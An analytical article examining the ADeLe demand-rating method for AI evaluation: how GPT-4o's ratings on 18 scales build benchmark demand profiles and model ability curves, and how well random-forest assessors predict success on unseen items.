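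The reliability study can't show whether GPT-4o's ratings for abstraction and logical reasoning are correlated because of a halo effect, in which how hard an item looks influences its rating on both scales. If people and GPT-4o both rated abstraction by how hard an item looked, they would still agree very well. And because people rated each item on only one scale, we don't know whether their ratings would be as strongly correlated across scales as GPT-4o's. The researchers could find out by having different people rate the same items for abstraction and for logical reasoning. If the correlation was much lower than GPT-4o's, even after allowing for noise in the human ratings, a halo effect in GPT-4o's ratings would be the likely explanation.

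### Agreeing on the wrong level

Unreliable ratings can't be a valid measure of demand. If 64% of the variance in a scale's ratings came from real differences between items, their correlation with any other measure could be at most 0.8, the square root of 0.64. Any relation between demand and success would therefore look weaker than it is.

High reliability, however, only shows that raters apply a rubric in the same way. The researchers accept that the levels have no ground truth and that people are not a gold standard. They reasonably treat agreement as a sign that people can understand the scales, but agreement doesn't show that the levels are correct. For example, the researchers suggest that the Sally-Anne test may be at level 4 for mind modelling. Even if every rater agreed on that level, most five-year-olds would still pass the test.

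## What do demand profiles reveal about benchmarks and models?

Several hundred of GPT-4o's ratings together can give a fair picture of what a benchmark requires, even though some are doubtful, as long as the errors don't all go the same way. A benchmark's *demand profile* shows how many of its items are at each level on each scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses these profiles to check whether 20 benchmarks measure what their makers say they measure. It then estimates the abilities of 15 language models from their results on the same items.

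### Claims and contents of 20 benchmarks

The researchers look for two qualities in a benchmark: *sensitivity*, which means that its items cover a range of levels on the scale it is meant to measure, and *specificity*, which means that they demand little on the other scales. A hundred plainly worded sums, all at level 2 for quantitative reasoning, would be specific but not sensitive. They could show whether a system can do sums at that level, but not how well it would do on harder ones. Physics problems at every level from 1 to 5 on the same scale would be sensitive, but a system might fail them because it didn't know the physics.

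Many of the 20 benchmarks lack one quality or the other. The Civil Service Examination is supposed to test logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on several other scales. LiveBench's Reasoning benchmark has the same problem. TimeQA, which tests reasoning about when events happened, has low demands throughout and covers a narrow range, so it can't separate good systems from excellent ones. MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of levels, but it does so on many scales at once.

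In a later post, the ADeLe Team scores 14 of the benchmarks for validity. The percentages match the number of scales that a benchmark is claimed to measure and does measure, divided by the number that meet at least one of those two conditions. For OmniMath, two scales meet both conditions and six meet at least one, which gives 33%. SciBench scores highest, at 40%, and MMLU-Pro gets 17%. Nine benchmarks get 0%, including the Civil Service Examination, TimeQA, the LSAT and the SAT.

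These scores are unnecessarily harsh. The Civil Service Examination does require logical reasoning. It probably gets 0% because the researchers want a minimum number of items at every level to count a scale as measured, and an exam for educated adults has little need for level 1 items. DeLeAn has no scale for reasoning about time, so the team had to judge TimeQA on other scales, such as quantitative and logical reasoning.

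Specificity also depends on which model is tested. A demand for level 2 verbal comprehension may make a weak model fail an item, but it will hardly affect a model whose comprehension is far above level 2. A set of logic puzzles could therefore be a fairly pure test of logic for the stronger model but partly a reading test for the weaker one.

The profile of the whole battery shows what AI benchmarks tend to leave out. Most items are at level 0 for mind modelling and for spatial reasoning, and few make high demands on verbal expression. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) also concludes that benchmarks largely neglect social reasoning. It says the same of metacognition, but GPT-4o put thousands of ADeLe items at level 3 or 4 on the metacognitive scales. Both could be right, because a benchmark can demand metacognition without measuring it if every item that needs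 a lot of metacognition needs just as much reasoning or knowledge.

### The argument over whether models can reason

The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* applies the rubrics to about 20 more sets of items, which researchers have used as evidence that language models can or cannot reason. The table shows some of them.

| Benchmark | Conclusion people drew | Typical reasoning levels | Other notable demands |
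|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary maths) | Models can reason | About 1 | Few |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | Models can reason | 2 to 3 | Knowledge of formal sciences |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | Models can reason | About 3 | Scientific knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed tasks) | Models can reason | 3 to 4 | Volume, atypicality |
| OlymMATH Easy (olympiad maths) | Models can't reason | About 3, some 4 | Knowledge of formal sciences |
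| OlymMATH Hard | Models can't reason | Mostly 4 | Knowledge of formal sciences |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | Models can't reason | 4 to 5 | Knowledge of formal sciences, volume, atypicality |

A small DeepSeek model (14 billion parameters) gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with low reasoning demands. It scores 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude either that the model can reason or that it can't, depending on the test. Microsoft's post about the research, *ADeLe*, attributes such differences to the tests, since the model is the same throughout. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) goes further and says that the finding resolves a long-running debate.

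The profiles remove the apparent contradiction, because the two sides were using tests with very different demands. But olympiad problems are obviously harder than grade-school ones, even without 18 scales. The profiles are more informative when they show that a harder benchmark doesn't require more reasoning. GPQA Diamond is a harder selection from a larger set of science questions, yet its reasoning levels are slightly lower than those of the full set. The extra difficulty seems to come mainly from knowledge. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one version that requires a number and one that requires a proof. The RIMO paper attributes the lower scores on proofs to weak mathematical reasoning, but the profile for proofs also shows higher demands for verbal expression and metacognition, and proofs are graded differently.

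The supplement presents these profiles alongside published scores but doesn't calculate the score each profile implies. A rough calculation for OlymMATH suggests that reasoning levels alone may not explain the fall from 61.8% to 13.3%. That fall is about 2.4 in log odds, while the typical reasoning level rises by at most one. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a one-level rise would reduce success from 61.8% only to about 37%. Either this model's curve is more than twice as steep, or other demands contribute to the fall. The supplement reports moderate increases in metacognition and slight ones in volume and atypicality, so a combination of causes is plausible.

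The most disputed case is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and found that they failed once the puzzles were large enough. It concluded that the models weren't really reasoning. According to the supplement, larger puzzles mainly increase volume, while the reasoning demands stay in the middle of the scale.

Simple arithmetic supports this reply, because a system's success rate can collapse as the puzzle grows even if no single move becomes harder. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves. If a system makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, it will complete a 7-disk puzzle (127 moves) 88% of the time, a 10-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and a 12-disk puzzle (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time.

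But Carpenter and colleagues used this puzzle to study goal management. On their account, extra disks can increase this cognitive demand, which also makes Raven's matrices hard. DeLeAn has no scale for goal management or working memory, and its developers argue that working memory isn't a very informative concept for AI systems. An extra disk therefore counts mostly as volume, which by definition is not a cognitive demand. Whether a failure on a large puzzle is a failure of reasoning depends partly on which scales DeLeAn includes.

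### From results to an ability

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers first select the items on which that scale is likely to matter most. An item at level 4 for knowledge of natural sciences counts towards that ability only if it is no higher than level 4 on any other scale. The medical question about the 58-year-old man is at level 4 for natural sciences but level 5 for applied sciences, so it counts only towards the model's ability in applied sciences.

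Items that make a demand on only one scale would be better evidence, but very few exist. Covering every combination of levels isn't possible either, because it would take more than 100 trillion items.

One of the models is Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Its estimate for natural sciences uses 3,785 items, with 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The researchers calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling logistic curve, called a *characteristic curve*:

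P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (midpoint − level)))

This curve has the same form as the two-parameter model, but its slope and midpoint describe the system instead of the item. The curve for Llama-3.1-405B gives an ability of 4.3, so the system should solve about half the items at that level, more than half at level 3 and fewer than half at level 5.

The curve doesn't depend on how many items there are at each level, provided there are enough. Every level with at least 100 items has the same weight in the fit, and levels with fewer items have less. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of these 3,785 items correctly. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 item would lower the model's average score to below 40%, but wouldn't change its success rate at each level or its ability of 4.3.

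Two further steps affect the result. The researchers add an artificial point, or *anchor*, at which the model has no success at level 20, and give it as much weight as all the real levels combined. They then define ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which for a logistic curve is:

area = ln(1 + exp(slope × midpoint)) / slope

When the curve is steep, the area under it is almost the same as the midpoint, the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. With a midpoint of 4.3 and a slope of 1, the area is 4.31. With a slope of 0.3, the area is 5.1, so the model would have less than a 50% chance of success at the ability level assigned to it. The difference can be larger for weak models. A model with a 50% chance of success at level 0 and a slope of 0.3 would have an ability of 2.3.

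The researchers prefer the area because it can't be negative and would also work with other kinds of curve. The project website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gives the simpler definition, the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The choice of definition matters for flat curves.

### Fifteen ability profiles

An *ability profile* lists a model's ability on each of the 18 scales. The researchers estimated profiles for models from three families. The models' overall accuracy on ADeLe ranged from 10% to 84%.

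| Family | Models and accuracy on ADeLe |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Babbage-002 (10%), Davinci-002 (16%), GPT-3.5 Turbo (41%), GPT-4o (71%), o1-mini (77%), o1 (84%) |
| Llama, by billions of parameters | 1 (22%), 3 (38%), 11 (46%), 90 (65%), 405 (68%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, by billions of parameters | 1.5 (35%), 7 (56%), 14 (70%), 32 (75%) |

The two o1 models and the four DeepSeek models use *chain of thought*: they write out intermediate steps before answering. The DeepSeek models are *distilled*, which means DeepSeek trained small existing models on the output of its much larger R1.

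Knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size, and were high in very large models and lower in small and distilled ones. The chain-of-thought models did clearly better on logical and quantitative reasoning and on identifying relevant information. More surprisingly, they also did better on mind modelling, even distilled models with as few as 7 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that social questions often require distinguishing what is true from what somebody believes, and that writing out the steps may help.

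The profiles can therefore separate models with similar averages. Llama-3.1-405B scored 68% and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 70%, but this general pattern suggests that the first relies more on knowledge and the second more on reasoning. A user with trivia questions should probably choose a different model from a user with logic puzzles.

Some curves are also more informative than others. The curves for attention and for calibrating knowns and unknowns fall steeply, so the demand level separates the items a model passes from those it fails. The curves for knowledge of social sciences are much flatter. A model's success on those items depends on more than the level of knowledge they require, perhaps because the scale covers many subjects and the model knows some of them less well.

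The causes of the differences between models are harder to identify. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4o and o1, and the two may differ in more than their use of chain of thought. The distilled models started from Qwen models, but the study didn't test those Qwen models without distillation. The distilled models' advantage over Llama in reasoning could therefore come partly from what Qwen had already learned.

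Within each family, abilities rose with size, but the step from the second-largest model to the largest added little on nearly every scale. According to the supplement, ability curves show this better than average scores do, because averages flatten as they approach 100%. But average accuracy on ADeLe as a whole shows much the same pattern, even far from 100%. Llama's rose only from 65% to 68% when the number of parameters more than quadrupled. The evidence for diminishing returns also comes from only one step in each of two families, and the largest Llama belongs to an earlier release than the other Llama models.

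None of the 15 models is newer than January 2025, and most date from 2024 or earlier. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since. Microsoft mentions GPT-5 and o1 as reasoning models with measurable gains, but gives no profile for GPT-5. Current models would probably pass so many of the battery's items that their abilities would be even harder to estimate.

### Abilities beyond the hardest items

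Some of the estimated abilities are above 5, the highest level in ADeLe. These estimates are extrapolations, because no item tested the models above that level.

Suppose a system passes 80% of the items at each level from 2 to 5. Its pass rate is flat, so a curve fitted to these results alone would never fall to 50%. If we add the anchor at level 20 and fit the curve by least squares, it falls to 50% at about level 8. If we put the anchor at level 10 instead, the curve falls to 50% at about level 6. The system's answers are the same in both cases, so the two-level difference comes entirely from the anchor.

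The researchers reply that success at level 20 should be practically zero, given what the levels mean. This is reasonable, since by their rule of thumb only one person in 10^19 could answer such an item. But it gives very little help in estimating where between levels 5 and 20 a particular model would start to fail. The anchor does no harm when a model already fails many of the items in the battery. For example, a curve with a midpoint of 4.3 and a slope of 1 is so close to zero at level 20 that an anchor there barely changes it. Estimates for the strongest models depend most on the anchor.

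Until the researchers add harder items, an estimated ability of 7 mostly means that this battery is too easy for the model on that scale.

### Which items are in the slice

According to the preprint, a system's ability doesn't change with the distribution of tasks. This is true when the number of items at each level changes, as the copied level 5 items show, but not when the mix of items within a level changes.

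Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in both logic and formal sciences. If an item is at level 4 on both scales and the model must succeed at both parts independently, its chance of passing is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A battery of such items would make its logical ability look lower than 4. If we replaced them with level-4 logic puzzles that need hardly any knowledge, the model would pass about half of them and its estimated ability would rise, although the model had not changed.

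According to the supplement, the slices depend on how the scales are correlated in the battery, which may make calibration poor when items are less pure. Because the scales overlap, the same olympiad problem can also count towards abstraction, logic and knowledge of formal sciences at once. Some of a model's ability scores may therefore be similar because they come from the same answers.

The researchers also made ADeLe-Light, a version with 6,179 items, by randomly removing 90% of the items that had many near neighbours in demand level. The profiles of the 15 models stayed nearly the same, so the estimates don't depend on having thousands of items with similar demands. But the remaining items come from the same benchmarks and have much the same combinations of demands, so a new battery built from different benchmarks would be a better test.

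Some scales also have very few items. The estimates for verbal expression use 290 items, only one of them at level 5. The spatial reasoning curves fit poorly for several models, which the supplement attributes to a lack of items at low levels. The supplement's defense of the estimates is that the margins of error at each level are generally small and that each curve draws on all the levels. But those margins don't account for mistakes in the ratings or a poor choice of curve.

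The researchers advise caution about the mind-modelling results because the slice has only about 300 items. In the supplement's plots, eleven of the models have 343 items in this slice, but the four DeepSeek models have 1,237. Several of the DeepSeek models' other slices are slightly smaller than those of the other models, as we would expect if the researchers had used different mind-modelling ratings for the DeepSeek curves. Whatever the reason, the evidence that small distilled models gained in mind modelling comes from comparing models on different items. The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o uses the same 343 items for both.

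Comparisons between scales need even more care. Saying that a model is better at natural science than at mind modelling assumes that a level means the same on both scales, and the Sally-Anne example gives some reason to doubt that. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to translate the levels into success rates for the world's population. An accurate translation would make such comparisons much safer.

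### What one model can't show

The ADeLe Team's main reply to critics who prefer standard psychometric methods is that each profile uses only one model's results. It points out that studies that looked for underlying factors in the scores of many models have found one, two or three, depending on the models and tests.

Using one model at a time has the advantage that testing a new model would not change Llama-3.1-405B's 4.3. The estimate still depends partly on other systems, because the 75% rule for choosing benchmarks affected which items are in each slice.

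We also can't learn from a single model whether the abilities are related to anything outside the battery, which is a question of nomothetic span. The 15 profiles provide some evidence, because knowledge abilities are related mainly to model size and reasoning abilities mainly to chain of thought. We wouldn't expect this difference if all 18 scales measured the same general ability.

The evidence is limited, however. The 15 models come from three families, and models in a family share much of their design and training, so they amount to far fewer than 15 independent cases. Size and training method also describe how a model was made and don't separately measure what it can do. The study doesn't report, for example, whether models with a high logical reasoning ability on ADeLe also do well on a separately built logic test, or whether that ability predicts their logic scores better than their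 overall accuracy does.

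## How well do demand levels predict success on unseen items?

If demand levels capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a system will pass. The ADeLe researchers tested this with assessors, which are trained on a system's past results to predict its success on other items. Assessors are given the item but not the system's answer to it.

The main assessor in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* is a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts items with a series of questions, such as whether an item is above level 3 for logical reasoning and, if so, whether its unguessability is above 80%. Each branch ends in a group of training items with a known success rate, and the forest predicts success on a new item by averaging the rates of the groups it falls into across the trees. The paper trains a separate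 forest for each of the 15 language models, using 19 ratings for each item (the 18 demand levels and unguessability).

### Ranking and calibration

The researchers score assessors in two ways. The first, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well an assessor ranks successes above failures. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half.

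Suppose a system passes three items, for which the assessor predicted a 90%, 70% and 40% chance of success, and fails two, for which it predicted 60% and 20%. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The success has the higher prediction in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The exception is the pair with the success at 40% and the failure at 60%. Random predictions would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

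*Expected calibration error* measures whether the probabilities are right on average. The researchers sort the predictions into ten equal ranges (0 to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on) and compare the average prediction in each range with the actual success rate:

calibration error = sum over ranges of (share of items in the range × |average prediction − success rate|)

Suppose an assessor predicts an 85% chance of success on each of 60 items, and the system passes 75% of them. For another 40 items it predicts 25%, and the system passes 30%. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates, weighted by the number of items in each group, which is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

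An assessor can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. One that predicted the system's average success rate for every item would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Halving all of a good assessor's predictions would leave its AUROC unchanged but make it badly calibrated.

### Ratings against wording

The researchers compared the ratings with two assessors that use an item's wording. One is a random forest that uses GloVe, an older method that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers. The forest uses the average of the lists for all the words in an item, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained further to predict success from the full text.

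The researchers ran three tests. For familiar tasks, they trained on nine-tenths of the items and predicted results on the rest, so the training data included items from the same tasks. For new tasks, they withheld whole tasks, though other tasks from the same benchmark could remain. For example, an assessor trained on MMLU-Pro's physics questions might have to predict results on its chemistry questions. For new benchmarks, they withheld an entire benchmark.

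The table gives the preprint's AUROC for each assessor, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| GloVe | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

The *Nature* version's AUROCs for the demand ratings are almost the same, at 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747. Two captions in its supplement swap the figures for new tasks and new benchmarks. Each AUROC is an average over the 15 models, weighted by each model's accuracy, so o1 counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002.

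On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand ratings rank items no better than the fine-tuned Llama's predictions do, but they give more accurate probabilities of success. They rank items slightly better than Llama's on new tasks, and the difference is larger on new benchmarks.

An AUROC of 0.84 may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* lists several sources of error that no description of the items could remove, including lucky guesses, randomness in a model's answers and grading mistakes. If a system's true chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across items, even an assessor that predicted each chance exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.83.

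But an assessor can also get a high AUROC by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. Suppose a system passes 80% of the items in one benchmark and 40% in another of the same size. An assessor that identified only an item's benchmark would have an AUROC of 0.71, although it couldn't distinguish items within the same benchmark. The averages for the whole battery don't show how much of the 0.84 comes from differences between benchmarks.

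The same example may explain why GloVe scored below chance. If we withhold the easier benchmark, an assessor that has learned only the average success rate in its training data will predict 40% for it. If we withhold the harder one, the assessor will predict 80%. Combining the two sets of predictions gives an AUROC of 0.29. The supplement's calibration plots for familiar tasks combine predictions from all the training rounds. If the researchers did the same for new benchmarks, an assessor that knew nothing about the individual items could easily score below 0.5. In that case, GloVe's 0.48 and the ratings' 0.75 would both be better results than they seem.

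Combining benchmarks can also make calibration look better than it is. If an assessor predicts a 70% chance of success on each item from two equally large new benchmarks, and the system passes 90% of the items in one and 50% in the other, the errors cancel out.

### Is the comparison fair?

GloVe is a weak baseline because it ignores word order. The fine-tuned Llama is a stronger one, but it had to work from the text of the items, whereas the random forest used demand levels assigned by GPT-4o, a much more capable model.

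The supplement allows a fairer comparison by repeating the test with ratings by Llama-3.1-8B. These ratings gave AUROCs of 0.803 on familiar tasks, 0.764 on new tasks and 0.714 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned Llama did better on the first two (0.840 and 0.788) and slightly worse on new benchmarks (0.692). Much of the ratings' advantage in ranking therefore depends on having a strong annotator, but they keep their advantage in calibration even with Llama as the annotator, with calibration errors of only 0.017, 0.025 and 0.042.

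The preprint also emphasizes that the random forest takes about four seconds to train on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor. This comparison leaves out the nearly 290,000 ratings that GPT-4o had to produce first, although researchers can reuse those for every system they test.

Evidence is mixed on whether better text representations could have narrowed the gap. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested assessors for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, using four ways of turning text into numbers, from simple word sequences to a modern OpenAI embedding model. None was consistently best. Most assessors were close to chance, and the best had AUROCs near 0.7. They did even worse at predicting results on another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

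These results suggest that replacing GloVe with a newer embedding might not have helped much. They also support the suspicion that some of the high AUROCs on ADeLe come from differences between benchmarks. GloVe reached 0.85 for GPT-4o on ADeLe's familiar tasks, well above anything Pacchiardi and colleagues found within MMLU-Pro alone. But Pacchiardi and colleagues did not test an assessor that uses demand ratings, so we can't tell how far one would have surpassed 0.7 on the same items.

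### Which ratings do the work?

The supplement also reports what happens when the assessor has fewer ratings or a simpler way of combining them.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six most important ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Without the extraneous dimensions | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
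| Extraneous dimensions only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| All 19, logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| All 19, one forest for all 15 models | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 |

Six ratings predict success on new benchmarks almost as well as 19 do. The six cover calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, conceptualization, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. The researchers chose them by shuffling each scale's ratings among the items and measuring how much worse the predictions became. They did this on the whole battery, including the benchmarks they later withheld, so the 0.742 is probably a little too high.

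Shuffling can also make a scale look less important than it is. If two scales are closely correlated, the assessor can still get most of the shuffled scale's information from the other one. This may be why logical reasoning is among the five most important ratings for the OpenAI and Llama models but not among the top ten for DeepSeek's. Or the DeepSeek models may reason well enough that most of their failures have other causes.

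When the researchers added ratings in order of importance, predictive performance levelled off after about eight, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. They warn against discarding the rest, because the most useful ratings vary between model families and probably between benchmarks.

The extraneous dimensions (atypicality, volume and unguessability) predict success fairly well without any cognitive or knowledge ratings, reaching 0.81 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. This is partly because unguessability separates multiple-choice questions from open ones. Atypicality may also help by indicating which items a model has seen before. Yet removing all three makes the assessor's predictions only slightly worse, so the other 16 ratings must contain much of the same information.

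Individual scales are much weaker predictors. The researchers measured how each scale's levels correlate with success on the items where no other demand is higher. The correlation was stronger than 0.25 for 14 of the 18 scales. Higher demands went with lower success on every scale except spatio-physical reasoning. The correlations were also weak for mind modelling, everyday knowledge and the social sciences. The researchers attribute these weak results to the battery having few demanding items on those scales.

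Logistic regression combines the ratings in a weighted sum, as Fischer's linear model does with an item's features. On average it does only moderately worse than the random forest, but its performance varies widely between models. On new benchmarks, its AUROC is 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for o1. For GPT-4o, the weighted sum predicts success almost as well as the random forest does.

Training one forest on the results of all 15 models provided 15 times as much data but hardly changed performance. The extra data contained no new items, so it added no new combinations of demands.

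### A single question about difficulty

GPT-4o may be able to tell which items are hard without the 18 rubrics. To test this, the researchers asked it to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, both with and without a written rubric for general difficulty.

Two other baselines use existing taxonomies. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, has six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Miller and Tang's taxonomy covers six kinds of task that people give language models, such as summarizing, reviewing work and retrieving information. GPT-4o rated the items on both, and the researchers trained random forests on these ratings. The table again gives AUROC, with calibration error in brackets.

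| Ratings | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic difficulty | 0.729 (0.001) | 0.704 (0.043) | 0.699 (0.090) |
| Generic difficulty with rubric | 0.704 (0.001) | 0.667 (0.039) | 0.660 (0.082) |
| Bloom | 0.659 (0.002) | 0.618 (0.052) | 0.582 (0.095) |
| Miller and Tang | 0.659 (0.003) | 0.594 (0.050) | 0.558 (0.089) |
| Bloom and generic difficulty | 0.765 (0.004) | 0.748 (0.036) | 0.706 (0.066) |
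| Miller and Tang and generic difficulty | 0.757 (0.005) | 0.723 (0.049) | 0.711 (0.061) |
| 19 demand ratings (preprint) | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |

The demand ratings beat every baseline in ranking. Their lead over the single question is 0.11 on both familiar and new tasks, but less than 0.05 on new benchmarks, where an explanation of difficulty would be most useful. The lead shrinks because the demand ratings lose 0.09 between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, while the single question loses only 0.03. Some of what the forest learns about how demands combine evidently applies only to the benchmarks it was trained on.

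The assessor only has to learn the success rate at each of five possible ratings, which makes its tiny calibration errors on familiar tasks less impressive. On new benchmarks, where those rates may change, its error is more than twice that of the demand ratings.

Having only five possible ratings also limits the AUROC, because many successes and failures get the same rating and count as ties. Nineteen ratings per item can distinguish far more items, whatever they measure. A tougher baseline would have been to ask GPT-4o for the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a typical language model would answer each item correctly.

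The two taxonomies are even weaker baselines. Miller and Tang classify what a user wants done, and a request for information can be trivial or nearly impossible. Bloom's levels come closer to describing difficulty, but recalling an obscure fact can be harder than analyzing a simple argument. The taxonomies' poor results therefore show that not every set of labels predicts success well, but they don't show that these 18 scales are the right ones.

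### Trouble with reasoning models

For models that write a long chain of thought, the demand ratings lose most of their advantage on new benchmarks. This table shows the preprint's AUROCs for some of the more capable models, alongside the supplement's results for the single question.

| Model | Accuracy | Ratings, familiar tasks | Ratings, new benchmarks | Fine-tuned Llama, new benchmarks | Generic difficulty, new benchmarks |
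|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek, 14 billion | 70% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek, 32 billion | 75% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

For o1, the most capable model in the study, the ratings rank items about as well as the fine-tuned Llama. For the two DeepSeek models in the table, GPT-4o's answer to one question about difficulty does slightly better than all 19 ratings. The ratings are still much better calibrated. For o1, their calibration error is 0.015, compared with 0.095 for the fine-tuned Llama.

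The preprint gives two reasons for the decline on new benchmarks. The 20 benchmarks make very different combinations of demands, so withholding one can leave the assessor with few similar items to learn from. The battery also has too few items hard enough to challenge the best models. The researchers expect that with a more varied battery, the assessor would perform as well on new benchmarks as on familiar tasks.

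A lack of hard items can't fully explain the drop. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fails about as many items as GPT-4o, yet its AUROC on new benchmarks is 0.69, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Random variation in its answers can't easily explain the drop either, since that would have made its results hard to predict on familiar tasks too. More likely, the relation between demands and success varies more across benchmarks for reasoning models than for other models. A long chain of thought might help a lot with some level 4 items and very little with others.

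GPT-4o may also be unusually predictable because the researchers removed items from the battery when the two graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers, without considering other models' answers. GPT-4o's role as the annotator seems to matter less, since GPT-4o was still the most predictable model on familiar and new tasks when DeepSeek-V3 supplied the ratings.

These results matter more now than they did when the researchers ran the study, because today's leading models also reason at length before answering.

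### Predicting from abilities alone

A random forest can predict success without a theory of how demands cause failure. It doesn't use an AI model's ability profile, and it can learn that a higher demand makes success more likely. It can also use a particular combination of ratings to identify which benchmark an item came from.

The supplement therefore includes an *algebraic assessor*, which makes predictions directly from abilities and demands. For each scale, it computes a chance of success with the Rasch equation, using the item's demand level as the difficulty. It then combines the 18 chances with the chance of guessing correctly:

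prediction = (average of chance^*r*)^(1/*r*)

The number *r* sets how much a single weakness matters. When *r* is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, so strengths can compensate for weaknesses. As *r* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which gives low values more influence. When *r* is very negative, the prediction is close to the lowest of the chances.

Of the three reported values, 0.25 performed best, with an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106. The geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.738 and the ordinary average 0.741. With the other taxonomies, the same method reached at most 0.700 for Bloom and 0.671 for Miller and Tang.

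An AUROC of 0.757 is respectable for a formula with no fitted weights, and for GPT-4o the formula reaches 0.83. But 0.757 is far below the random forest's 0.838 on familiar tasks, and only slightly above the 0.742 that a forest gets from the three extraneous dimensions. The test is also somewhat lenient, because the abilities come from results on the same battery.

The formula also conflicts with the preprint's non-compensatory example, in which a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability is below the second demand. The system's chances of success on the four scales taken separately are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If guessing is left out, the formula with *r* = 0.25 gives a 57% chance of success on the item. Multiplying the four chances, as Embretson's multicomponent models do, gives 7%.

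The problem grows with the number of scales. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of success on each of 17 scales, a 5% chance on the remaining one and a 25% chance of guessing correctly. The formula predicts that it will pass 80% of the time, compared with 89% if it had no weakness. The single insufficient ability, which is supposed to explain failure, lowers the prediction by only nine percentage points.

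The geometric mean has the opposite problem with open questions. When the answer can't be guessed, the guessing term is 0, which makes the prediction 0 no matter how able the system is.

A different formula could probably predict better. The current one gives every scale the same slope, although the researchers had already found that some characteristic curves are much steeper than others. It also gives a scale the same weight whether or not the item makes any demand on it. The measurement layouts that Burden and colleagues used avoid this by specifying in advance how the abilities combine. Until someone does the same for DeLeAn's scales, the strong predictions will come mainly from a random forest that learns the combinations from data.

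### From ranking items to using a system

A good AUROC is not enough for a user to know when to trust a system. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the *predictably valid region*, the share of items a user can accept while keeping the error rate within a chosen limit. Suppose that, of 100 items, the 40 with the highest predicted chance of success include four failures, and accepting any more items would push the error rate above 10%. The region for a 10% limit is then 40%.

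This measure depends on both the system and its assessor. A system that always failed would be perfectly predictable but have no valid region. On MMLU-Pro, the best pairs of system and assessor did well with a 20% limit on errors, but their valid regions shrank drastically at 10% and almost disappeared with limits below 5%. An assessor that ranks items moderately well can therefore be of little use where errors must be rare.

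Predicting a system's score on a whole benchmark is easier than predicting its success on each item, because the errors can cancel out. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, use demand ratings to choose a small set of items to represent the full benchmark. They group items with similar profiles across 16 ratings, test the system on one item from each group, and give items from larger groups more weight in the estimated score.

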